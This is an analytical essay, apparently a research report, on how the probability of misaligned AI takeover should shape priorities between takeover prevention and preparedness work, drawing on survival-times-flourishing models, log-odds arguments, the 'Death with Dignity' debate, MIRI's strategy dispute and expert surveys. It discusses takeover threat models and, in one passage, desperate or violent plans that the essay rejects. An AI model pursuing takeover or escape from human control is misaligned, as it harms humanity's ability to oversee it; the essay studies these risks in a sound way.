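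The essay's last main section uses the model to set priorities. It values work on survival at how easily the chance of survival can be changed, times the chance of flourishing. It values work on flourishing the same way, with the roles swapped. Work on flourishing therefore does the most good when survival is likely and flourishing could go either way, and work on survival does the most good in the reverse case. If both chances are low, neither kind of work achieves much. Moorhouse adds that some ways of preventing takeover may work best in worlds with good prospects for flourishing. These could be worth more than measures that lower p slightly further but work best in worlds with poor prospects.

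Moorhouse acknowledges that the model has serious limits. A low chance of success doesn't show that effort is useless, because α could be high. He notes that α varies enormously between problems and that later units of effort on the same problem may shift the log-odds by very different amounts. The variance formula also requires α to be independent of the true chance. If effort shifted the log-odds five times as far in the 98% world of the earlier example as in the 4.7% world, the expected gain would triple, to about 0.082 times the α of the 4.7% world. Moorhouse doubts that categories as abstract as survival and flourishing would hold up if we understood the situation well. He recommends paying most attention to concrete interventions, and says a twofold change in either direction "feels like small change" given so much uncertainty.

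A commenter on the essay's forum summary, *Is flourishing predetermined?*, objected that possible futures are more unevenly spread than the model allows. They range from ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years to the settlement of many galaxies, with large gaps in between, and a yes-or-no category such as "flourishing" hides these differences. The objection matters less for takeover, which is closer to a yes-or-no event.

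### Three assumptions about takeover work

The model can now be compared with other ways in which takeover work might respond to p. By the S × F formula, the value of takeover work relative to preparedness is:

(F × fall in p) / ((1 − p) × change in F)

Suppose that F stays the same, and that a given amount of preparedness work always changes it by the same amount. The effect of a higher p on the ratio then depends only on how the fall in p changes as p rises. There are three natural assumptions:

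- Takeover work removes a fixed number of percentage points. The ratio is then proportional to 1/(1 − p).
- Takeover work removes a fixed fraction of p. The ratio is then proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of takeover.
- Takeover work shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. The fall in p is α × p × (1 − p), so the (1 − p) cancels and the ratio is proportional to p alone.

The table gives this report's own calculations of how much a higher p multiplies the relative value of takeover work.

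| Change in p | Fixed percentage points | Fixed fraction of p | Fixed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 70% | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| 70% to 99% | 30 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 10% to 99% | 90 | 891 | 9.9 |

The assumptions give the most different results when takeover is very likely, which is where the mootness objection looks strongest. If work to prevent takeover removes a fixed fraction of p, someone whose estimate of p rises from 70% to 99% should value that work 42 times as highly as before, relative to preparedness work. If it shifts the log-odds of takeover by a fixed amount, they should barely change their priorities, so even near-certain takeover does not by itself make preparedness work negligible by comparison.

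Preparedness and takeover prevention both depend on the same small chance of survival. At a takeover probability of 99%, preparedness matters only in the 1% of cases without a takeover, and prevention work only multiplies that 1% by a modest factor. As the probability rises from 70% to 99%, the value of preparedness falls 30-fold and that of prevention about 21-fold, so both lose nearly all their absolute value. A donor choosing between AI and malaria would have a strong reason to choose malaria, but a donor dividing a fixed AI budget would have only a weak reason to move money from preparedness to takeover prevention.

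Moorhouse's exchange with Greg Colbourn held tractability constant, so its numbers relied on the second assumption, a fixed fraction of p. In the framework that many effective altruists use, tractability means the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Forethought points out that raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% and raising it from 80% to 90% both solve half of the remaining problem, so they count as equally tractable even though the second adds ten times as many percentage points. With a fixed shift in log-odds instead, the gap between Moorhouse's two people, at 60% and 1%, shrinks from a factor of about 150 to 60. In Colbourn's version, where one person is at 90%, it shrinks from about 890 to 90. These gaps are still large, mostly because the other person is at 1%. Between people at 60% and 90%, the factor is only 1.5 under the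 same assumption.

Uncertainty about the true chance of takeover further weakens the case for takeover work. The value of preparedness work depends only on the average chance of survival, so polarised views don't reduce it. In the earlier example, a person puts p at 70% because they think the true chance is probably 98% and otherwise about 4.7%. Dividing their expected gain of 0.027α by their 30% chance of survival gives about 0.09α, the same result as for someone who knew that the true chance was 9%. For this comparison, the polarised person should set priorities as if p were 9%, because most of their chance of survival comes from the possibility that the true chance of takeover is only 4.7%.

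The log-odds assumption can also apply to preparedness. Suppose F is treated as the chance of a mostly great future, and a unit of preparedness effort shifts its log-odds by the same α. Then, ignoring uncertainty about p and F, takeover work is p/(1 − F) times as valuable as preparedness. They are equally valuable when p is 1 − F, the same break-even point as before. But even if takeover is almost certain, takeover work can be at most about 1.1 times as valuable as preparedness when F is 10%, and at most twice as valuable when F is 50%.

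Anyone who accepts these estimates and strongly prefers takeover work must therefore think that it shifts the log-odds further. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed roughly this question with his colleague Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, and guessed that a future under broadly democratic human control would achieve 10% to 20% of the best possible value. He ranked what the people in control decide to do above misalignment as a source of variation in how well the future goes, but he thought most people should work on takeover because it is easier to influence.

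With his numbers, p/(1 − F) is about 0.4, so to justify his priority, effort would have to shift the log-odds of takeover about 2.5 times as far as it shifts the log-odds of a great future. If Moorhouse is right about the twofold difference in uncertainty penalties, the required ratio falls to about 1.25. An advantage of that size seems easy to believe, but claiming it is much weaker than claiming that preparedness is pointless.

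### Which assumption fits a high takeover probability

The assumption that a given amount of work adds a fixed number of percentage points is hard to defend near the extremes. It implies that work that raises the chance of survival from 30% to 31%, a relative improvement of about 3%, would also double it from 1% to 2%. If survival is that unlikely because the problem is extremely hard, doubling the chance should usually take more work than that. The character in Yudkowsky's dialogue made the same mistake when she hoped to add ten percentage points to a nearly hopeless project's chance of success.

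A better case for a fixed fraction comes partly from medicine. Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that two standard guides, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, tell clinicians to combine a patient's own baseline risk with a treatment's relative risk. The relative risk, or risk ratio, is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Clinicians could instead use the survival ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding the bad outcome with and without treatment. The choice matters because halving the risk of death from 2% to 1% barely changes the chance of survival, while halving it from 80% to 40% triples that chance.

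*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) derives a rule for choosing between the risk ratio and the survival ratio. Under certain assumptions about the biological "switches" that turn a treatment's effect on or off, the risk ratio stays stable between settings if the treatment reduces risk, and the survival ratio stays stable if it increases risk. For example, if a drug saves a third of the patients who would otherwise die, and whether it works doesn't depend on how ill they were, it cuts the risk of death by a third in any group. A safety measure could similarly stop one in ten of the takeovers that would otherwise happen, however likely takeover was.

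When p is high, the doubtful condition is independence. People who put the probability of takeover at 99% often do so because they expect alignment techniques to fail, and if they are right, the next technique will probably fail too. In that case, the reason p is high also makes the work less effective. By contrast, a patient's baseline risk might come from age or weight, which may have little to do with whether a drug works.

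A similar problem affects the idea of layers of defence. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) models the risk from each source as the product of the failure rates of the protective layers against it. Halving any layer's failure rate then halves the risk from that source. But if three equally strong, independent layers leave a 99% chance of takeover, each must fail about 99.7% of the time. Halving that rate would mean turning a defence that almost never works into one that works about half the time. Whether anyone can do that for a fixed amount of money is the question at issue.

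The result is different if there are several independent dangers, which the same source allows for. If p is high because there are many separate routes to takeover, closing one that has a 50% chance of causing takeover doubles the chance of survival, whether from 40% to 80% or from 1% to 2%. Danger from the other routes reduces the value of closing that route and the value of preparedness in the same proportion, as an independent pandemic risk would. The comparison between them stays the same, much as it does at a high p under the log-odds assumption.

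A simple model of research also leads to fixed log-odds. Suppose alignment succeeds only if the quality of the research passes some threshold, and our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. Raising the expected quality by a given amount then shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount wherever the threshold lies. This result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, raising p from 70% to 99% would multiply the relative value of takeover work by 2.3 instead of 1.4. With much heavier tails, its relative value could fall. Fixed log-odds seems the most reasonable default of the three for technical alignment work, but nobody has shown that real research behaves this way.

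Someone may also assign a high p because they expect people to make little effort to prevent takeover. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that takeover risk would be 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Moving from the second situation to the first would cut the odds of takeover by a factor of about 40. If he is right, a person who puts p at 75% because they expect neglect has no reason to think the problem is intractable. But these are one researcher's guesses about what would follow from very different levels of political will, and a donor can't use them to work out how much political will another million dollars would create.

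Work to stop anyone from building superintelligence may be the most important exception to the log-odds assumption. Its success depends on governments and companies, so it doesn't necessarily become harder when alignment is harder. MIRI, whose leaders are very pessimistic about alignment, said in its 2024 strategy update that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

A rough calculation, again this report's own, shows why that makes sense. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and that preparedness is equally useful whether we survive through a halt or through successful alignment. If the chance of takeover given construction rises from 10% to 99%, the overall p rises from 9% to about 89%. Cutting the chance of construction by one percentage point then becomes about 83 times as valuable relative to preparedness. Alignment research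 that shifts the log-odds of takeover given construction by a fixed amount becomes slightly less valuable relative to preparedness, because most of the remaining chance of survival now comes from nobody building superintelligence. Colbourn's pessimism is therefore a much stronger argument for his moratorium campaign than for moving money from preparedness to alignment research. However, this calculation does not estimate how many percentage points a campaign could take off the chance of construction.

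## Acting in the worlds where one can make a difference

Alignment research and a campaign to halt superintelligence each help only in some of the worlds we might live in. Many people who work on AI risk handle this uncertainty by acting as if they live in a world where their actions matter, because in any other world what they do makes no difference.

To apply the heuristic exactly, take each way the world might be, multiply its probability by the difference an action would make there, and add up the results:

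value of an action = sum over worlds of (probability of the world × difference the action makes in it)

Considering only the worlds where one can make a difference gives the same answer as an ordinary expected value calculation, because a world where an action changes nothing adds zero to that action's expected value. But which worlds can be left out depends on the action. If nobody can align a superintelligence, alignment research can't change the outcome, but a campaign to halt AI development might. If takeover was never a threat, neither would make a difference, but work on digital minds could matter a great deal.

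People often shorten the heuristic by leaving out probability. They pick the world where their work would matter most and assume they live in it, however unlikely it is. Suppose one project would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in a world with a probability of 1%, and another would raise it by 2 points in worlds with a combined probability of 40%. The shortened heuristic favours the first project, but the second does more good because it raises the overall chance of survival by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the first.

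Weighting also shows how much to plan for each world. Suppose someone campaigning for AI regulation thinks there is a 60% chance that political appetite for it will be low, a 30% chance that it will be middling and a 10% chance that it will be high. If the appetite is low, any law that passes will be too weak, and if it is high, a good law will pass without the campaigner. If the work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival in the middling case and 1 point in each of the others, its expected value is 2.2 points, of which 1.5 come from the middling case. The campaigner should therefore plan mainly for a middling appetite, even though it is unlikely, but more than a quarter of the value comes from the low-appetite case.

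A related mistake came up in an April 2026 argument about whether AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", a demand for resources that rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Defenders of AI safety sometimes reply that it can't be one because the chance of doom is high, but the work could still have only a tiny chance of preventing doom. In one thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

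The relevant probability is the chance that your own effort averts a takeover, and a high p doesn't establish that this chance is large. A separate argument that it isn't tiny is that the heads of governments and AI companies are only a few acquaintances away from many of the people who might work on the problem. Anyone making that argument should also subtract the chance that their effort causes a takeover. People in the field think that some respected work increases the risk, though they disagree about which work.

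### An example with lost, open and safe worlds

Suppose a person thinks that 60% of the worlds they might live in are lost, meaning AI takes over whatever anyone does. Another 30% are safe, because takeover never becomes a serious threat. The remaining 10% are open, with even odds of takeover. The probability of takeover is then 65%, with 60 percentage points from the lost worlds and 5 from the open ones.

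Work to prevent takeover can change the outcome only in the open 10% of worlds. Preventing takeover in all of them would raise the chance of survival from 35% to 40%, a relative gain of one-seventh. Preparedness work can help in the whole 35% of worlds that survive. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance of survival (S) times the value of the future given survival (F), so preparedness work that raised F by one-seventh, for instance from 10% to 11.4%, would do as much good as preventing takeover in every open world.

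This argument for preparedness leaves out how much the same effort would achieve in each area. Suppose the same budget could either cut the chance of takeover in the open worlds by 10 points or raise F by 1 point. Spending it on preparedness gains 0.35% of the value of the best feasible future. Spending it on takeover work adds 1 point to the overall chance of survival, which is worth 0.1% of that value if F is 10% and 0.5% if F is 50%. Under the heuristic, preparedness is therefore the better use of the budget if F is 10%, and takeover work is better if F is 50%.

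The answer also depends on how the person reached 65%. Someone else might think that 40% of worlds are lost, 50% are open with even odds and 10% are safe. Their p is also 65%, and preparedness still pays off in 35% of worlds. But the same 10-point cut in the open worlds now adds 5 points to the chance of survival, so takeover work is five times as valuable as before. It beats preparedness even if F is 10%. (This is a simple case of the earlier result that uncertainty about the true chance of takeover reduces what effort can achieve.)

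A fair comparison applies the heuristic to preparedness too. Preparedness makes a difference only if humans stay in control and the quality of their future is still undecided. If it is undecided in only a fifth of the worlds where humans stay in control, preparedness can make a difference in 7% of all worlds, which is less than the 10% where takeover work can. Comparing that 10% with the full 35% of worlds where humans stay in control applies the heuristic only to takeover work.

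### Playing to one's outs

The best-known version of the heuristic comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A narrow defeat counts the same as a crushing one, so a player who is far behind gains nothing by limiting the damage. A good player works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays on the assumption that one of them will turn up. If 2 of the 40 cards left in the deck would win, the player has a 5% chance of drawing one next. If every other draw loses regardless, the player should choose the move that makes the best use of those two cards.

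*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) applies this to AI takeover. It replies to "Death with Dignity", which Eliezer Yudkowsky published on April Fool's Day but meant mostly seriously. Yudkowsky argued that humanity will almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and suggested that people stop hoping to save the world and aim instead for humanity to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds a unit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero.

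The reply accepts Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument, and its author calls the two strategies identical but disagrees with him about motivation. The author found the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing; it usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. A card player who is losing, by contrast, can know the odds and still try hard to win.

The two strategies do differ. A commenter pointed out that maximising log-odds may not fit standard theories of rational choice. Doubling the odds of survival adds the same amount in log-odds whether the chance rises from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 33% to 50%, but the second change is worth more than 1,600 times as much in expected value. Someone who thinks the true chance might be either 0.01% or 33% should therefore work mostly for the 33% world, though they would have no reason to prefer it if they counted only units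 of dignity.

The card game analogy has an important flaw, because card players know what is in their decks and people working on AI risk don't. The author acknowledges this and says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. But if the main advice is to learn more about the situation, the heuristic gives little direction. One commenter compared the most promising work to tidying a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are, and thought "dignity" described this better than "outs".

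The analogy also treats all defeats as equal, although some futures after a takeover could be much better than others. A person who ignores the worlds where AI takes over would miss the value of work that improves them.

### How people misuse the heuristic

People can misjudge which worlds are open. The example above treated 60% of worlds as completely lost, but few people could tell a lost world from one where effort helps a little. Suppose takeover work cuts the chance of takeover by 10 points in the open worlds and by 1 point in the supposedly lost ones. Weighted by probability, the supposedly lost worlds contribute 0.6 points to the overall reduction and the open ones contribute 1 point, so ignoring the former misses more than a third of the benefit. Writing down small effects instead of rounding them to zero avoids this error, although nobody can estimate a 1-point effect with much confidence.

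A similar mistake is to plan only for the case where alignment is easy, because "we're doomed anyway" if it is hard. Survival is more likely if alignment is easy, but other people may then solve the problem without the researcher's help. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of being hard and a 20% chance of being easy, and a researcher could cut the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points in the hard case and 1 point in the easy one. Weighted by probability, the expected reduction is 0.08 points from work on the hard case and 0.2 from work on the easy one. If companies would solve most of the easy version themselves, so that the researcher could cut the risk by only 0.2 points there, the expected reduction from work on the easy case falls to 0.04 points, half that of the hard case.

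Yudkowsky worried mainly that people would stack convenient assumptions. They meet an unwelcome claim, reason that they would be doomed if it were true, assume that it is false, and then do the same with the next one. If five such assumptions each have an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 3%. He thought anyone could get away with this about once, and that people who do it rarely keep count.

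*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies that some unlikely assumptions are legitimate, because a successful plan may need several things to go right. Suppose a plan has four necessary parts, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The whole plan has a 0.8% chance, and someone who doubles the chance for one part doubles it to 1.6%. When deciding how to do their part, this person can reasonably assume that the other three will succeed, since their work is useless otherwise. But when they compare the plan with a different one, they must include the 2.7% chance that the other three succeed, and stacked assumptions do harm when people leave it out.

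The heuristic can also seem to excuse reckless acts. If the world is lost by default, a desperate plan appears to cost nothing. The author answers that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Commenters found this too quick, for several reasons:

- Nobody knows all the outs. A plan that looks like the only chance may ruin others that the planner never noticed.
- The best available out may still not be worth taking. A drastic measure that improved the chance of survival by 2 points might justify a lot of suffering, but the same measure might not be worth it for 0.02 points.
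- It is much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem, so a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one.
- A hundred people who each played to a different out would often work at cross-purposes.

The author accepted that damage was a legitimate concern but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. The author gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This example is not very comforting, since the attack killed people despite its poor execution.

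A better reply is that, under the heuristic, a world counts as safe if it will be safe when people carry on as normal, so a reckless act could still make it dangerous. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points in the open 10% of worlds and lowers it by 2 points in the safe 30%. Across all worlds, the gain is 0.5 points and the loss is 0.6, so the plan does net harm, though it would look beneficial to anyone who ignored the safe worlds.

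Searching for decisive actions can also bias which plans people find. If a small group imagines stories in which it personally prevents a takeover, many will begin with the group gaining power, because power helps with almost any plan. These stories will rarely include work in which no single person is decisive, such as persuading AI companies to cooperate on safety, even if that work does more good on average. However, some people think commercial pressure is too strong for such cooperation to be realistic.

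### MIRI's disagreement with its critics over which worlds to work for

In 2025, MIRI staff and several critics argued about which worlds are worth working on. The critics thought AI systems roughly as capable as human experts might exist for a few years before anyone built superintelligence, and that researchers could use those systems for safety work and learn from their failures. One critic said a three-year window like this made takeover look about a third as likely.

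A MIRI staff member saw the choice as between improving the odds in worlds with such a window and steering towards worlds where governments pause development. This person thought nobody could predict the period before superintelligence with much confidence, and that people who planned around the window were too sure of its shape. In their view, the critics were adding up unlikely stories that together seemed to reduce the risk a lot.

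The two sides also disagreed about how much the window would help. One participant on MIRI's side compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and everything its keepers learned while it was small will have to work that day without a test. If 24 things change at that point, the keepers might have seen early signs of 12 and anticipated another 6, but the last 6 would surprise them. A critic replied that a change in conditions doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought MIRI needed to show which differences would cause safety measures to fail.

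The heuristic can at least show how much the choice between projects depends on whether the lessons of the window carry over. Suppose the window has a 40% chance of happening, and a programme of safety research would cut the chance of takeover in those worlds by 5 points. The research would then cut the overall chance by 2 points. Suppose also that a political campaign could raise the chance of a long pause by 1 point, and a pause would cut the chance of takeover from 90% to 10%. The campaign would then cut the overall chance by 0.8 points, less than the research. But if the lessons mostly fail to carry over and the research achieves only 1 point in those worlds, its overall gain falls to 0.4 points and the campaign does more good.

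Neither side's evidence settles which figure is closer to the truth. The critic who predicted the window objected that MIRI's argument skipped over years that would change the situation, and said the choice between the window and a pause was not the main point. He compared MIRI's argument to warning of an invasion on the East Coast when it might just as easily come on the West. His objection can be right even if MIRI's policy is the best one.

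The dispute also matters for preparedness work. A pause would give governments more time to decide about space treaties and AI rights. If safety research saves us during the window instead, governments may have to make those decisions quickly, in a society already full of highly capable AI. Someone planning preparedness work therefore needs a view on how we are likely to survive.

### When survival is unlikely

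MacAskill's case for improving F, the value of the future if we survive, assumes a fairly high chance of survival, but improving F can also add more value than reducing risk when survival is unlikely. If the chance of survival is 1%, removing all the risk would multiply the expected value of the future by 100. Preparedness that multiplied F by more than 100 would increase that expected value even more.

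Preparedness mainly improves the worlds that avoid AI takeover. Most of these are ordinary worlds if avoiding takeover is likely, but if it is unlikely, something unusual probably prevented it, such as a small group using AI to seize power, terrorists attacking enough data centres to halt AI development, or civilisation collapsing and losing most of its knowledge. Some people conclude that nobody who expects a takeover should focus on preparedness, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. They argue that the surviving worlds are harder to reason about and vary more, and that whatever prevented takeover may also have erased earlier preparedness work.

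**Surviving worlds may be strange.** We estimate the effects of our actions from familiar trends and institutions, which may not exist in such worlds. For example, if scientists could copy human minds onto computers by 2030, economic forecasts based on today's workforce would be of little use.

Assuming that we survive can even change moral beliefs. For example, a person might give even odds to the idea that human minds are special. If they are special, this person sees a 20% chance that nobody can build machines as intelligent as humans and a 20% chance that animals matter as much as people. If they are not special, the chances are 2% and 80%, respectively. The person also thinks survival is certain if such machines are impossible and has a 2% chance otherwise. Assuming survival then lowers the person's probability that animals matter as much as people from 50% to about 29%, because survival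 is evidence that human minds are special.

This effect is real, and it is a reason to do the calculation for the surviving worlds. It doesn't show that preparedness is useless, because people who know how their beliefs should shift can choose their work accordingly. The more serious problem is practical, since few people can follow such links between seemingly unrelated questions.

The argument also has an important exception. Suppose survival depends entirely on the random numbers a company uses to start one training run, and 1% of the possible numbers produce a safe AI. Survival is then very unlikely, but the surviving worlds are ordinary except for one lucky run. People who make the argument accept this exception but expect more of the surviving worlds to involve widespread disruption than localised luck.

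That expectation depends on why someone's p is high. In the example of lost, open and safe worlds, 30 of the 35 percentage points of survival come from worlds where takeover was never a serious threat. AI may be surprising in these worlds, but their governments and economies could be quite familiar. Someone who sees a 95% chance that alignment is nearly impossible and a 5% chance that it is easy is in a similar position. The argument is much stronger for people who are certain that alignment will fail, because they expect to survive only if something stops development.

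**Surviving worlds may vary more.** Suppose governments of ordinary competence will let AI companies cause a catastrophe. We might survive because governments respond unusually well to early accidents, or because they are unusually foolish and start a nuclear war over something minor. A reform that shifts power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and worsen it in the second, so people who disagree about which case is more likely would disagree about whether the reform is good. Planners also have more worlds to consider and are more likely to be clueless about some of them.

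A spatial model gives some support to the idea. In this model, possible worlds are points on a plane, most of them near the centre. Marks are scattered across the plane, most labelled extinction and a few labelled survival, and each point takes the label of its nearest mark. If most of the central area belongs to extinction, the surviving points may lie in small regions far apart.

The worlds where we survive don't have to be very different from one another. Suppose the competence of governments follows a normal distribution, and we survive only if it is more than two standard deviations from the average in either direction. About 5% of worlds survive, and the variance in competence among them is 5.7 times the variance among all worlds. If we survive only when competence is more than two standard deviations above average, about 2% of worlds survive, and the variance among them is about a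 ninth of the variance among all worlds. Survival is less likely in the second case, yet the surviving worlds are much more alike. A low chance of survival therefore makes the surviving worlds more varied only if there are several very different ways to survive.

Someone who thinks a strict international moratorium is the only way to avoid AI takeover has a fairly narrow set of worlds to prepare for. They would need to ask who would control AI research under the moratorium and how it would end, which are difficult questions but known in advance.

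**The event that prevents a takeover may also undo earlier work.** If current policies lead to a takeover, survival suggests that something disrupted those policies. That disruption may also have eliminated earlier laws or treaties. If 80% of surviving worlds follow an upheaval that wipes out a given reform, the reform keeps only a fifth of its value.

This reason seems the strongest of the three when applied to work that depends on existing institutions. It is weaker for research, written proposals and trained people, which can outlast the governments they were meant for. An upheaval may make such work more useful, because leaders who have to write new rules quickly will look for plans that already exist. If the upheaval is a deliberate halt to AI development, campaigners can try to get good provisions into the agreement.

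All three reasons justify discounting preparedness at high values of p, but nobody has shown how large the discount should be. In some models, the size matters a lot. Under the earlier log-odds assumption for both kinds of work, with p at 99% and F at 10%, a tenfold discount would raise the value of takeover work from about 1.1 to 11 times that of preparedness. Takeover work may also need a discount, because alignment research is wasted in worlds where a war destroys the data centres.

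### The worlds that takeover prevention saves

Thinking about the worlds where one's work counts can also weaken the case for preventing takeover. Phil Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) raised this point about existential risk in general. Trammell considers two hypotheses about human psychology, that violence will continue to decline until people live in permanent peace, or that some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and keep causing wars. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, but a war that ends civilisation is much more likely if people are permanently violent. Someone who prevents such a war has therefore probably saved a violent world. If that world's future would be bad enough, saving it could do harm.

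Forethought applies the same idea to S and F with a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average risk is 20% and the average value of F is 10%. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our work. A catastrophe is 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that we live in it. Our estimate of F falls from 10% to 1.9%, and each extra percentage point of survival is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

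If anything, the example understates the fall, because F is conditional on survival, which is more likely in the well-run world. With this adjustment, F starts at about 12% and falls more than sixfold.

However, the calculation assumes that prevention removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. The table shows the average F of the worlds that prevention saves under each of the three earlier assumptions about how takeover work affects the risk. It also includes a more dangerous case, with a risk of 60% in the well-run world and 99% in the badly run one.

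| What prevention changes by a fixed amount | Average F of saved worlds, risks of 2% and 38% | Average F of saved worlds, risks of 60% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of risk | 10% | 10% |
| Fraction of the risk | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Log-odds of catastrophe | 2.4% | 18.3% |

In the dangerous case, F given survival is about 18.6%. If prevention shifts the log-odds, the worlds it saves are almost as good as the average surviving world, because the badly run world is nearly always lost and effort mostly helps the well-run one. MacAskill's point is therefore strongest for people who think takeover is fairly unlikely. For people who think it is very likely, the penalty depends on how prevention works and could almost disappear.

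The point also depends on why takeover happens. If the main cause is careless companies and weak governments, preventing a takeover suggests that the world is badly run. If the main cause is that alignment is technically hard, a takeover could threaten a well-run world almost as much, so preventing one is weak evidence about the people in charge. Commenters on Trammell's post made a similar objection about nuclear war. An accidental launch would be poor evidence that humans are permanently violent, and even a deliberate one might be better evidence about a single leader or crisis than about human nature.

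Forethought gives a technical reason why worlds saved from AI takeover might be better than average. We don't know how capable an AI can become with a given amount of computing power. If the limit is very high, AI may become dangerous quickly, which raises the risk of takeover, but a civilisation that survived could also create more value with the same computers. A prevented takeover would then be evidence that we live in a world with a lot to gain. Forethought calls the question debatable, but thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger because it is unclear how closely risk and value are linked through computing.

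In the example of lost, open and safe worlds, the value of takeover work depends on the quality of the open worlds. If F were 11% in the safe worlds and 4% in the open ones, it would average 10% across the survivors, but takeover work would be worth only two-fifths of what that average implies. If F were 8% in the safe worlds and 22% in the open ones, the average would still be 10%, but takeover work would be worth 2.2 times what it implies.

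Forethought sees no strong reason to expect a matching penalty for preparedness, in which success at raising F would be evidence of a low chance of survival. Some preparedness work may even be more valuable because risk and quality are linked. Trammell discussed efforts to extend moral concern to more beings. If these efforts also reduce the risk of catastrophe, they do so by making people more compassionate, so the worlds they save are disproportionately good. Better collective decision-making could work the same way if it made governments both more careful with AI and wiser about the future they would control.

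## What people estimate and what the numbers mean

Each of these calculations requires a value for p, the probability of takeover, and most readers will use someone else's estimate. Published estimates of disaster from AI range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement, but some exists because people are answering different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports a large recent survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It is the project's fourth survey since 2016 of researchers who publish at top AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

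The main risk question concerns the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so about a quarter of these researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

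The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2%, which is close to the later mean of 18%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their minds. The mean is also the better figure for the formula S × F, because expected value falls in proportion to p. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should therefore use the mean of 18% rather than the median of 10%.

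With a 10% response rate, worried researchers could be overrepresented, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is reassuring about bias but less so about accuracy, because if having thought about the question makes no difference to the answers, they may not reflect much thought. AI Impacts also believes its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and this could bias the result in the other direction.

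Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction, and that four differently worded questions got medians of 5% or 10%. The wording still made some difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

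Wording matters far more in the survey's questions about timing. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The answers about risk seem to vary less with wording, but they come from the same people.

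### Forecasting panels and safety specialists

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) about the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

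Neither figure is a takeover probability. Both would include a plague that a terrorist designed with AI, but not a takeover in which an AI system killed few people. The same panel also considered the loss of democracy, a problem that preparedness work addresses directly. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The two outcomes differ greatly in severity, but the experts clearly don't think takeover is the only thing likely to go wrong if progress is rapid.

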